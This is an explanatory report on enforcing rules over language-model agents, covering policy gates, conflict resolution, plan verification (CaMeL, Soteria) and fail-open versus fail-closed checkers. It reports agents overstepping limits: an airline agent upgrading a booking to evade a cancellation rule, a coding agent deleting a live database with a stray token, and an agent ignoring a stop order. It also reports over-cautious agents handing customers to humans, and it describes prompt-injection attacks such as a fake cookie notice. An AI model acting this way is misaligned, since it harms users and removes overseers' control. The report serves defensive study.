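Rules that people write by hand can also be wrong. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu tested four deterministic gates on the τ²-bench airline tasks. Each gate is a small program that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. If a gate crashes, the call goes through.

One gate checks the fare, the booking time, the insurance and which flights have been flown, and blocks cancellations that the policy does not allow. Another blocks baggage changes that charge the wrong amount or remove bags. A third blocks any change to the number of passengers, and the last blocks changes to records that the agent has not read.

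Reddy and colleagues ran all 50 tasks five times with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as the agent. Without the gates, it succeeded in 74 of 250 attempts, or 29.6%. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. With the gates, it succeeded in 105 attempts, or 42.0%, an estimated gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). When they repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 attempts per task, the gates raised the success rate from 30.8% to 43.1%.

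Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where the gates blocked something. Success on these tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

They also checked each block against the benchmark's reference solution and counted it as a mistake if the solution made the same change. Besides the four gates, they audited a fifth that restricts changes to basic-economy bookings. The table's last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed one gate from the set of five.

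| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Mistaken | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

The cancellation gate was right every time, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was right in only 5% of cases because its rule was badly written. Both gates were deterministic, so each enforced its rule perfectly. An airline that tested only whether its checker blocked the actions the rules prohibited would have missed the problem.

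The audit method compares a gate's decisions with a reference solution, so it can count a correct refusal as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues report a case in which the reference solution upgrades a basic-economy booking and then changes its flights. Their agent tried to change the flights before upgrading, and the checker correctly refused because the policy forbids flight changes in basic economy. Such cases may explain a few of the baggage gate's errors, but 40 out of 42 is too many to attribute to the order of steps without further evidence.

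Reddy and colleagues included two tests in which they expected the gates to help little. The retail tools in τ²-bench already reject many forbidden changes, and on eight retail tasks, success went from 40 of 64 attempts without gates to 37 of 64 with them. Much of the drop came from a programming error that made one gate block corrected requests the tool would have accepted. The other test used 200 entries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where tools usually report bad calls as errors. The gate never blocked anything, and success went from 52.5% without it to 51.0% with it.

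The positive result comes from one set of tasks, and Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the same airline policy that those tasks test. They also did not separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of telling the agent why. In one task, the gates repeatedly blocked the agent, and it failed all five attempts. In another, the customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. With the gates, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, because the cancellation gate checked the booking instead of relying on what the customer said.

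### Rules that contradict each other

Even if every stakeholder's rules are correct, they may not be compatible. KAoS detects three types of conflict between a pair of rules.

| Conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| One rule permits an action and another forbids it | The airline lets its agent pay refunds, but the payment company forbids refunds to new cards |
| One rule requires an action and another waives it | The airline requires a written notice after every change, but a corporate client's contract waives notices to its staff |
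| One rule requires an action and another forbids it | The airline requires a notice after every cancellation, but a customer has opted out of all messages |

KAoS looks for pairs of rules with opposing types and uses a theorem prover to check whether any action could fall under both. This works even if the rules' authors wrote at different levels of detail. *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which one rule lets an agent contact anyone in a group, while a newer rule forbids it to contact one particular member. The second rule doesn't include the group, but the prover can infer that the two overlap.

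KAoS can then remove the overlap by a procedure called harmonization:

1. It sorts the rules by precedence.
2. It compares each rule with all the rules below it.
3. When it finds a conflict, it removes the lower rule and replaces it with new rules that cover everything except the overlap.
4. The new rules inherit the old one's precedence and date, and KAoS keeps a link to the original so that an administrator can restore it.

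The third step is a subtraction of sets. Each rule covers a set of agents, a set of actions, and a set of values for every other property. Let L₁, …, Lₙ be these sets for the lower rule and H₁, …, Hₙ the same sets for the higher one. The kth new rule covers:

(L₁ ∩ H₁) × … × (Lₖ₋₁ ∩ Hₖ₋₁) × (Lₖ \ Hₖ) × Lₖ₊₁ × … × Lₙ

The symbol ∩ means the values that both sets contain, and Lₖ \ Hₖ means the values in Lₖ but not in Hₖ. Each new rule therefore covers the cases that match the higher rule on every earlier property but differ from it on property k.

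Suppose the airline permits four agents to issue refunds and vouchers in any of five amount bands, which makes 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 cases. Agents 3 and 4 come from a new contractor, and the payment company forbids them to issue refunds in the top three bands. That prohibition covers 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 cases and has the higher priority. KAoS replaces the airline's permission with three narrower ones:

| New permission | Agents | Actions | Amount bands | Cases |
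|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents outside the prohibition | 1 and 2 | Refunds and vouchers | All five | 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 |
| Actions outside the prohibition | 3 and 4 | Vouchers | All five | 2 × 1 × 5 = 10 |
| Bands outside the prohibition | 3 and 4 | Refunds | Lowest two | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |

The new permissions cover 34 cases, the original 40 minus the 6 that the payment company forbids, and none of them overlap. If KAoS started with the amount bands, then took agents and then actions, it would produce permissions of 16, 12 and 6 cases. These would permit the same cases, but an administrator might find them harder to understand.

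The outcome depends on which rule has priority. If the airline's permission ranked higher, KAoS would subtract its 40 cases from the 6 covered by the payment company's prohibition, and the prohibition would disappear. The link to the original rule matters because if the payment company later withdrew its prohibition and nobody restored the airline's original permission, no rule would cover those six cases, and the default would decide them.

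Administrators could also settle a conflict by deleting a rule or changing its priority. The KAoS developers were working on a way to split a rule so that its overlapping part could have a different priority from the rest.

Rules can also cause trouble without conflicting. Jung and colleagues describe one rule that forbids agents in a domain from communicating with each other and another that forbids them from communicating with anyone outside it. KAoS finds no conflict because both are prohibitions, but together they stop the agents from communicating at all. The developers hoped to flag such combinations in the future. The airline could face the same problem if the payment company allowed refunds only to the original card and the airline's fraud team forbade refunds to cards reported stolen. A customer whose card was reported stolen could then not get a refund.

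### Who wins a conflict

Every method of settling conflicts gives some stakeholders more power than others.

| Method | Whom it favours | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Higher number wins | Whoever assigns the numbers | Other stakeholders must trust that person |
| Newest rule wins | Whoever edited last | A routine edit can override an important rule |
| Prohibition wins | Whoever wants to stop an action | Only the prohibition's author can make exceptions |
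| A person decides | Whoever employs that person | Slow, and decisions may be inconsistent |

KAoS ranked rules by both number and date, giving precedence to higher numbers and more recent updates. If an author did not choose a number, the rule could inherit one from the author or from the type of action. In the airline's case, the airline would probably assign the numbers, so the payment company would have no guarantee that its rule ranked above the airline's. Using dates alone would be worse for the payment company, because an airline manager could override its prohibition by saving a newer permission.

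In Cedar and FORGE, any applicable prohibition overrides any permission, so the payment company can rely on its own prohibition without reading anyone else's rules, including permissions that the airline adds later. AWS has also proved that the order in which Cedar evaluates rules does not affect the verdict. Giving prohibitions priority is probably the best default for stakeholders who don't know or trust each other.

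But letting prohibitions override permissions makes exceptions difficult. In an example from Cedar's documentation, one rule permits Jane to do anything with a particular photo, while another forbids anyone but the owner to view photos tagged "Private". The photo has that tag and belongs to Kevin, so Cedar refuses Jane's request to view it, despite the permission written specifically for her. To let her view it, someone would have to change the prohibition. Likewise, the airline could not permit refunds to replacement cards until the payment company added that exception to its own rule. One careless prohibition from any stakeholder can also stop the agent completely.

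Craven also describes the opposite arrangement, in which permissions take precedence. This favours stakeholders who want work done, but one overly broad permission would override the payment company's rule. A combined policy can also return "conflict" as a verdict and leave the decision to a higher level.

Several recent designs use more than one criterion to resolve conflicts between rules. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) compares priority numbers first. If they are equal, a denial beats a requirement for approval, which beats a permission. UPA compares specificity, and then version, only among the remaining rules, which all give the same verdict. A narrow exception therefore overrides a general prohibition only if the exception's author gives it a higher priority number.

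*SARC* (2026) combines strict constraints so that any one of them can block an action. When it must rank matters for escalation, it puts regulation first, then contracts, then operational rules, much as some designers of self-driving cars rank traffic rules. This order favours the regulator over the payment company, and the payment company over the airline's managers. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends writing such rankings as explicit rules about rules, so that auditors can inspect the reason for a decision.

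Other systems have agents vote, ask a language model to settle the conflict, or choose the policy whose wording is most similar to the request. Baracaldo objects that choosing by similarity brings chance into a decision that should be deterministic. She also notes that no current method gives formal guarantees when a vague content policy conflicts with a strict access rule. SARC does not let a language model settle conflicts while the agent is working, because nobody could audit the result. Administrators must settle conflicts in advance, or the system must escalate them.

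In KAoS, an administrator chose which rule should take precedence when the system's other criteria could not determine it. The administrator made this choice when somebody changed the rules, so the customer usually does not have to wait for it. But if the airline employs the administrator, the payment company may reasonably doubt that its interests will get equal weight.

Human judgment is most useful when one rule requires an action and another forbids it, because ranking prohibitions first leaves the requirement unmet. In Craven's framework, an obligation can trigger a request for the action, but the request still needs authorization. For the customer who has opted out of messages, the system would block the cancellation notice and record that the airline has broken its obligation. Somebody then has to decide whether the opt-out covers cancellation notices or only advertising, and rewrite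 one of the two rules.

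## Planning under rules the planner does not control

However the stakeholders settle their conflicts, the airline's agent has to serve customers under the resulting rules. The agent asked the Toronto traveller to confirm a cancellation before finding out that the airline did not allow it. A planner with access to the rule could have offered the cheaper return flight straight away. Developers can connect planning and enforcement in four main ways, and can combine them.

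| Arrangement | What the planner learns, and when | If the planner ignores a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints inside the planner | The rules, while it builds the plan | Nothing else stops the action |
| Disclosure with outside enforcement | The rules, before it plans | The enforcement point blocks the action |
| Verification of the plan | Faults in the plan, before the agent acts | The verifier rejects the plan, but the agent may still depart from an approved one |
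| Refusals only | One rule at a time, after a forbidden attempt | The enforcement point blocks the action |

### Constraints inside the planner

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, argued that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way of making them safe. They worked with a classical planner, which uses a description of each action's requirements and effects to search for a combination of actions that reaches the goal. These planners already checked whether one step would undo something another step needed, and Weld and Etzioni extended the check to conditions that people want left unchanged.

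A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the plan must not make false. If an action's effects would violate the constraint, the planner can look for another action or add steps that remove the threat, using tactics that Weld and Etzioni call confrontation and evasion. For example, if a flight change must never leave the customer without a seat, the planner determines that it must book the new flight before cancelling the old one, so nobody has to write that order into a rule.

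Under a "restore" constraint, the agent may disturb a condition temporarily but should restore it afterwards. Dont-disturb constraints override the planner's goals, so the planner abandons a task that it cannot complete without violating one. Restore constraints do not override its goals, so the planner may complete a task even if it cannot restore the condition.

All of this depends on the planner working correctly. If its description of "cancel" omits that the operation also releases the customer's seat on the return flight, the planner will not detect the threat. A bug in the search could let a forbidden step into the plan, and another part of the agent could issue a cancellation that was never in the plan. A separate checker that used the same descriptions would also miss the loss of the return seat, but it could catch the other two errors. Language models add a further problem because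 they don't systematically compare each action's effects with the constraints, and putting a rule in the prompt doesn't add that comparison.

*APIA* (Meyer and Inclezan, 2021) describes a later design, in which an agent plans by logical inference from its goals, its knowledge of the world and a set of authorizations and obligations. The agent grades the actions it might take at each moment as strongly compliant if the rules permit all of them, non-compliant if the rules forbid any, and weakly compliant if the rules forbid none but leave some undecided. Obligations have no middle grade. The agent complies only if it does everything they require and refrains from everything they prohibit.

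The agent's controller chooses how strictly the agent follows the rules. For example, it may prefer strongly compliant plans but accept weakly compliant ones if no strongly compliant plan exists. The architecture that Meyer and Inclezan extended had only two settings, in which the agent either ignored policies or treated forbidden actions as impossible.

An agent like this can plan ahead to meet its duties, which a checker that only blocks actions cannot make it do. But the payment company would have to trust the airline to choose a strict setting. When APIA makes a new plan, it treats all the agent's past actions as compliant, so an agent that once had no acceptable option can still aim to comply from then on. An auditor would therefore need a separate record of what the agent had done.

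### Learning only from refusals

A planner can also start without knowing the rules and learn about each one when the enforcement point refuses an action. This works with agents that the airline did not build, and it lets a stakeholder keep a rule secret, such as the payment company's test for fraud. However, the agent wastes attempts, and it may promise a customer something before a refusal shows that it cannot do it.

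How well an agent recovers from a refusal depends on what information the refusal contains and on whether a permitted route exists. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a favourable case. Its system, TACIT, has the agent write short Scala programs instead of issuing separate tool calls. A program can use a file or a network connection only if it holds a value that grants access, and the Scala compiler tracks which parts of the program can use each one. Secret data is wrapped so that only functions without outside effects can process it. If a program tries to send the secret elsewhere, the compiler rejects it with an error message, and the agent can write another version.

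The compiler checks each program before any of it runs, whereas a checker that reviews one tool call at a time may block the third step of a task after the first two have taken effect.

On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the programs needed another attempt, depending on the model and the domain, and the agents usually succeeded within one or two retries. Their success rates were 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. But the recurring errors that Odersky and colleagues describe were programming slips, such as a missing dollar sign. The function for cancelling a booking accepted any reference number, so the compiler did not enforce the rule about flown flights. The experiment shows that agents can correct a faulty program, but not how they cope when a stakeholder forbids the action they wanted to take.

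Agents have more trouble recovering from a refusal when the task depends on the forbidden action. Agents running under FORGE usually recovered from a refusal in the airline tasks but seldom did in AgentDojo, where the rules often blocked the only way to complete the task. Feedback cannot help an agent finish a task that has no permitted route, but a clear refusal can prompt it to stop trying and ask a person.

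### Telling the planner the rules

Developers can also give the planner the rules while keeping enforcement outside it. The planner can then avoid forbidden actions, but enforcement still does not depend on the planner following the rules.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* with an agent called PRUDENTIA, built on FIDES, the earlier system whose rules Palumbo and colleagues also ran on FORGE. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and treats anything derived from both as untrusted. It stores untrusted tool results in variables that the planner can pass to other tools without reading. If the planner opens a variable, its whole context becomes untrusted, and many later actions then need a person's approval.

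The FIDES planner does not know these rules, so it may open an email unnecessarily and then be unable to send a reply on its own. Kolluri and colleagues left the underlying enforcement unchanged, but added each tool's policy to its description and told the planner the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can also ask a person to vouch for the data. If a harmless email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

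Kolluri and colleagues measure how much an agent can do with limited human help:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k human interventions) / (all tasks)

With k = 0, an agent has to finish the task without taking any action that needs approval. The results below are for the AgentDojo tasks, run with OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Tasks completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Approval required for every consequential action | 24.3% |
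| Labels and policy checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted data | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA, which also tells the planner the rules | 59.1% |

Endorsements count as human interventions, so they can't explain the nine-point gain over FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues did not test disclosure alone, so the planning step and the worked examples in PRUDENTIA's prompt may explain part of the gain. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 interventions across the completed tasks instead of 36.8, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

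These counts assume that a person approves every request, and they exclude unsuccessful runs. In most unsuccessful runs, the agent kept attempting actions that failed the policy check. The experiment let those actions through, but the agent still made no progress.

A planner that knows the rules can also look for ways around them. He and colleagues recorded an airline conversation in which a customer wanted to cancel two bookings. The agent had the written policy but no checker. It upgraded one booking to business class, which the airline allows customers to cancel, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but the agent received full marks on τ²-bench.

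An outside checker might not stop the workaround either. None of Soteria's 24 formal airline rules forbids an upgrade before a cancellation, so an agent that looked up the booking again after the upgrade would satisfy the eligibility rule. If the airline objects, somebody has to add a rule that bases eligibility on the cabin the customer originally booked.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

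An agent can also commit to a plan before it reads anything that an attacker could have written. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this with two language models and an interpreter, the software that runs the plan. Suppose a member of the airline's staff asks the agent to send a summary of a customer's complaint to Julie, a supervisor. The planner might write this simplified program:

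```
complaint = read_complaint("K7")
summary   = quarantined_model("Summarise this", complaint)
send_message(recipient="Julie", text=summary)
```

1. The planner, which CaMeL calls the privileged model, writes the program from the request and the tool descriptions. It never reads the complaint.
2. The interpreter fetches the complaint and stores it in a variable.
3. The quarantined model reads the complaint and writes the summary. It has no tools, so a planted instruction cannot make it act.
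4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the security policies before each tool call. As TechSpot explains, it can block a sensitive action or ask the user to confirm it.

If the complaint contains an instruction to send customer records to a stranger, the agent will not carry it out, because the program has no such step. The planted text can still distort the summary or put private details into it. The policies are there to limit this kind of attack, for instance by forbidding the agent to send private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

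This design treats the user as trustworthy. That suits an assistant that works for its user, but the airline's agent takes requests from customers who may lie to get a refund. The airline would have to add the flown-flight rule as a policy, or enforce it in the booking system.

CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has received any, so it needs a full description of what each tool returns. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues supplied these descriptions and tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

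Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any security policies, so the loss comes from the way CaMeL plans. Policies could add to that loss, and how much would depend heavily on the rules chosen, as Palumbo and colleagues found with FORGE.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo to groups of agents. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so for that model CaMeL had a drawback and no measurable benefit on the benchmark. The researchers warn against relying on GPT-5.5's score, because in large tests, attackers who adapt to the defence have succeeded against every leading model tested.

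The attacks that got past CaMeL all relied on one agent putting untrusted text into its instructions to another. The second agent's planner treated those instructions as if they came from its user. Passing the untrusted text through a separate channel, which the second planner cannot read, stopped all of these attacks.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a competing system, reports a much larger drop in completed tasks. In its tests, CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. CaMeL's published code had to be adapted to the test setup, which may have lowered its score.

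Fixed plans also become long when the agent cannot predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to prepare for cookie notices, failed clicks and browsers that may or may not be open. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that the agent did not use. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

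An attacker can also exploit those branches. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's website. The attacker misled the agent about what was on the screen without adding a step to the plan. A policy is hard to apply to this attack because the interpreter can't determine from a click's coordinates whether the click closes a notice or opens a malicious page.

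CaMeL's plans are also hard to verify before they run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes this to features of Python such as dynamic typing, which lets a variable hold any type of data, and recommends writing plans in a more restricted language.

### How Soteria verifies a cancellation

Soteria uses a restricted language and checks the whole plan against the rules before the agent acts. For each benchmark, He and colleagues had a language model draft formal versions of the policy and of each tool's requirements and guarantees. They then corrected the drafts by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark.

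The planner writes its plan as a guarded transition system. This is a set of states joined by steps, where a condition called a guard determines whether the agent may take a step. The faulty cancellation plan, which omits the check for flown flights, looks like this:

```
LOOKUP:      look up the booking             -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:   work out hours since booking    -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES: if hours <= 24                  -> DO_CANCEL
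             otherwise                       -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:   cancel the booking              -> DONE
```

For each state s, Soteria computes Σ(s), a description of everything that could be true when the plan reaches s. It then uses Dafny, an automatic program verifier, to check three properties.

**Tool requirements.** Each call must satisfy the tool's requirements. If the agent calls tool a with arguments v when guard g holds, and P is the tool's requirement, then Dafny has to prove:

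Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v)

**Progress.** The plan must not get stuck. Every state has to be reachable, and at least one of its guards must hold whenever the agent gets there:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

CHECK_RULES passes, because the number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24.

Every path through the plan has to satisfy the airline's rules. Dafny keeps an imaginary log of the calls on each path and looks for a flown-flight check on the same booking before each cancellation. The path that ends in DONE cancels a booking without that check, so Soteria rejects the plan.

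Soteria then sends the planner a description of the fault. The planner adds a state that checks for flown flights between LOOKUP and CHECK_AGE, and Soteria verifies the new version. The planner may retry up to eight times. If every attempt fails, Soteria uses the version that passed the most checks and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't verify.

Verifying every path of a plan also covers duties that a checker of single actions cannot enforce in advance. For example, one file-handling rule requires the agent to read each file back after writing it. Soteria can confirm that the agent reads the file back after each write on every successful path, although the agent still has to follow the plan.

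Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for common procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can call a sub-plan as if it were a tool, and the verifier relies on the sub-plan's stated guarantees instead of checking its steps again. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

The agent receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. For example, if a booking is 26 hours old, the cancellation branch is removed. The agent may still choose calls outside the flowchart, so a separate monitor checks each call against the rules and the tool's requirements.

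Suppose the agent looks up the booking and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor blocks the call with a message to check for flown flights first. The agent checks and finds none, and its second attempt to cancel succeeds. If it had found a flown flight, the plan would have led it to refuse the customer's request. When the plan contains no alternative, the agent has to work one out from the reason for the block.

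Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the agent can take only the steps in the plan. If the customer asks about a second booking halfway through the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup even though no rule forbids it. The normal mode allows it.

### How much the verified plan adds

He et al. ran the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench with four versions of Soteria, adding one component at a time. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking any formal rule.

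| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verification added | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Runtime monitor added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plans removed few violations, probably because the agents often departed from them. Violations stopped only when the monitor checked the agents' calls. With Gemini 3 Flash, the share of tasks completed stayed at 62% under the monitor, so the whole rise in success came from eliminating violations.

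The experiment did not include a test of the monitor without a plan, so it cannot show what the plan adds to the monitor. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, an earlier monitor that applies rules without verifying plans. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Soteria had only three planning retries in those runs. In a single run with eight retries, Soteria scored 60% and AgentSpec 50%.

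Stronger models gained more from Soteria. Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate rose from 64.0% without a safeguard to 88.0% with Soteria on the airline tasks, and from 53.5% to 90.4% on the retail tasks. Without a plan, it often gathered the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change. A monitor that only blocks actions can't fix excessive caution, so these results are the best evidence for giving an agent a plan to follow.

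But the unguarded agents may have been unusually weak. In the FORGE tests, the older Claude Opus 4.5 outscored the unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 even without a checker. With FORGE, which does not verify plans, Opus 4.5 came within two percentage points of Soteria's 88.0%. The scores are not strictly comparable, because He and colleagues ran their models at low reasoning effort and the two experiments differ in other ways. Still, Soteria probably leads a good checker by much less than it leads the agents in its own tests.

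The zero violations also need careful reading. He and colleagues counted violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a monitor that works correctly should produce a count of zero. The result doesn't establish that the agents followed the airline's written policy, and the published formulas are looser than the policy in several places:

- The airline accepts insurance as grounds for cancelling only if it covers the customer's reason. The formula accepts any insured booking.
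- Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula allows either amount in both cases.
- The customer must say yes before the agent changes the database. No formula covers this, because the answer appears in the conversation and not in a tool call.

He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. These changes improved the rules, but they meant the final rules were not independent of the tasks used to test them. An airline writing its own rules would not have the benchmark's results to correct them against.

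Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies, which is expensive in long conversations. The average cost of an airline task rose from 3.1 to 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents with Claude Opus 4.6.

Planning reduced the cost per task on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and programming tasks in which the agent receives one request and needs only one plan. With Claude Opus 4.6, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43 cents. But the share of tasks completed also fell, from 30.2% (13 of 43) to 18.6% (eight of 43). Only five of the original 13 complied with all the formal rules, so He and colleagues count the change as an improvement from five successes to eight.

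Whether that is an improvement depends on which rules the agent broke. One of Toolathlon's formal rules bans deleting resources in live systems, and enforcing it could justify losing a few completed tasks. Others require the agent to list a folder before writing to it and to reread every file afterwards. Many users would rather have the right file even if the agent skipped those steps.

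## When the planner, the agent or the checker fails

Soteria's monitor kept agents within its rules even when they departed from their plans. But the monitor needs a working computer, current rules and correct facts, and it can lose any of them. How much protection remains depends on which part fails.

| Failure | What still holds | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is wrong | Every rule on actions that pass through the enforcement point | The goal, and protection from harms that no rule covers |
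| The agent departs from its plan | The same rules | Anything that only the plan guaranteed |
| The agent stops halfway | Prohibitions | Duties it has not yet carried out |
| The checker crashes | All prohibitions if the system then blocks every action, none if it allows every action | Permitted work or protection, depending on that setting |
| The policy store is unreachable | Rules already copied to the enforcement points | New rules and withdrawn permissions |
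| The checker receives false facts | Correct reasoning from those facts | Any assurance that the verdict fits reality |

### An agent that goes wrong or stops

If the airline's agent misunderstands a customer and plans to cancel the wrong trip, the checker blocks the cancellation only if a rule forbids it. It will block the cancellation if a flight on that booking has already been flown, but may allow it if the booking is unused and the consent rule accepts any earlier "yes".

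An agent that departs from a sound plan faces the same checks, provided they exist outside its instructions. At PocketOS, a company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms, they did not. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives the founder Jer Crane's account:

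1. During a routine task, the agent found that some credentials did not match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation.
4. One call deleted the volume, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

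The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS later recovered the data, and PC Gamer's *Here we go again* credits Railway's involvement.

The agent's instructions told it never to run destructive git commands (git tracks versions of code) unless the user asked. A call to Railway isn't a git command, so a checker that enforced the rule literally would have let the deletion through. Moving the rule out of the prompt would therefore not have been enough. A token that worked only for domains would have stopped the deletion whatever the instructions were. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), Crane also put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. When he asked the agent for its reasons, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking. The model wrote that explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what caused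 the deletion.

In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, Lambert (2026) mentions that two months earlier, an agent running on OpenClaw began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, even though she had explicitly told it to stop. A stop order typed into the chat is another instruction that the model may not follow, so a reliable stop control has to end the agent's process or withdraw its credentials.

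An agent can also stop too early. Suppose the airline's agent cancels an unused booking and crashes before it requests the refund. The agent has done nothing forbidden, but the airline owes the customer a refund that no program is processing. A KAoS monitor could try to fix the problem or impose a sanction, such as reporting the lapse to a service that tracks agents' reputations. A sanction may influence whoever runs the agent, but it doesn't get the customer the refund.

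To recover, the airline needs a record that it owes the refund, which must survive the crash, and another program that can issue the refund. If the agent records the refund due only after the cancellation, a crash between the two steps leaves no such record. The booking system can avoid this by saving the cancellation and the refund due in a single step.

### Losing the connection to the rules

The KAoS developers wanted enforcement to continue through attacks and the failure of any combination of components. Each enforcer keeps its own copy of the policies, so it can keep allowing and blocking actions after it loses access to the central directory. According to Uszok and colleagues, the worst result is that the directory temporarily cannot send policy changes to enforcers.

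Suppose the payment company learns at two o'clock that criminals control a contractor's agents, and it withdraws their permission to issue refunds. If the connection is down until four, local copies of that permission will keep allowing the refunds for two more hours. The airline could make each copy expire after 15 minutes unless the directory renews it. That would limit the criminals to 15 minutes, but any outage longer than that would stop every refund.

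An enforcer may also depend on the directory for facts, such as which agents belong to a group. If the directory is unavailable, an enforcer that has saved the membership list can keep making decisions from it, though the list may be out of date. Without a saved list, KAoS errs towards refusal.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

A crashed checker returns no verdict, so the enforcement point needs a setting that either allows actions while the checker is not working (fail-open) or blocks them (fail-closed).

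The four hand-written gates that Reddy and colleagues tested fail open, so a crashed gate leaves the agent no worse off than an agent without gates. Lambert designed his personal assistant to fail closed. His server treats every tool as able to change data unless its description marks it as read-only, so a new tool that he forgets to label still needs his approval. The assistant can only queue calls that change data, and the server runs exactly the version that Lambert approves, within ten minutes. If the approval step breaks, no data changes. The assistant therefore can't change anything in the background, and the design still depends on correct labels, because a tool wrongly marked as read-only skips the queue.

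A comparison of costs shows what the choice depends on. Let q be the share of proposed actions that the policy forbids, H the average harm from carrying one out, and B the average loss from blocking a permitted action. During an outage, failing open costs qH per proposed action and failing closed costs (1 − q)B. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when

qH > (1 − q)B

Suppose 2% of refund requests break a rule, a wrong refund costs the airline $400, and delaying a correct one costs $5. Failing open then costs $8.00 per request and failing closed costs $4.90. If a forbidden flight lookup does $10 of harm and the other figures stay the same, failing open costs $0.20 per lookup and failing closed still costs $4.90. The airline should probably fail closed for refunds and open for lookups. Assaraf, the Coralogix chief executive whom Help Net Security interviewed, grades everyday controls similarly,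 with the strictest for irreversible actions.

The calculation treats q as fixed, but an attacker can change it. Someone who can crash the checker will do so just before sending forbidden requests, so during the outage most requests may be forbidden. This is the main argument for failing closed wherever outsiders can reach or overload the checker. But failing closed also lets the same attacker shut down the airline's whole service by crashing the checker.

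### When blocking is dangerous

The comparison also assumes that a blocked action leaves things as they were, which isn't true partway through a flight change. If the checker crashes between the cancellation and the new booking, failing closed leaves the customer without a seat, and other people may buy the remaining seats while the checker is down.
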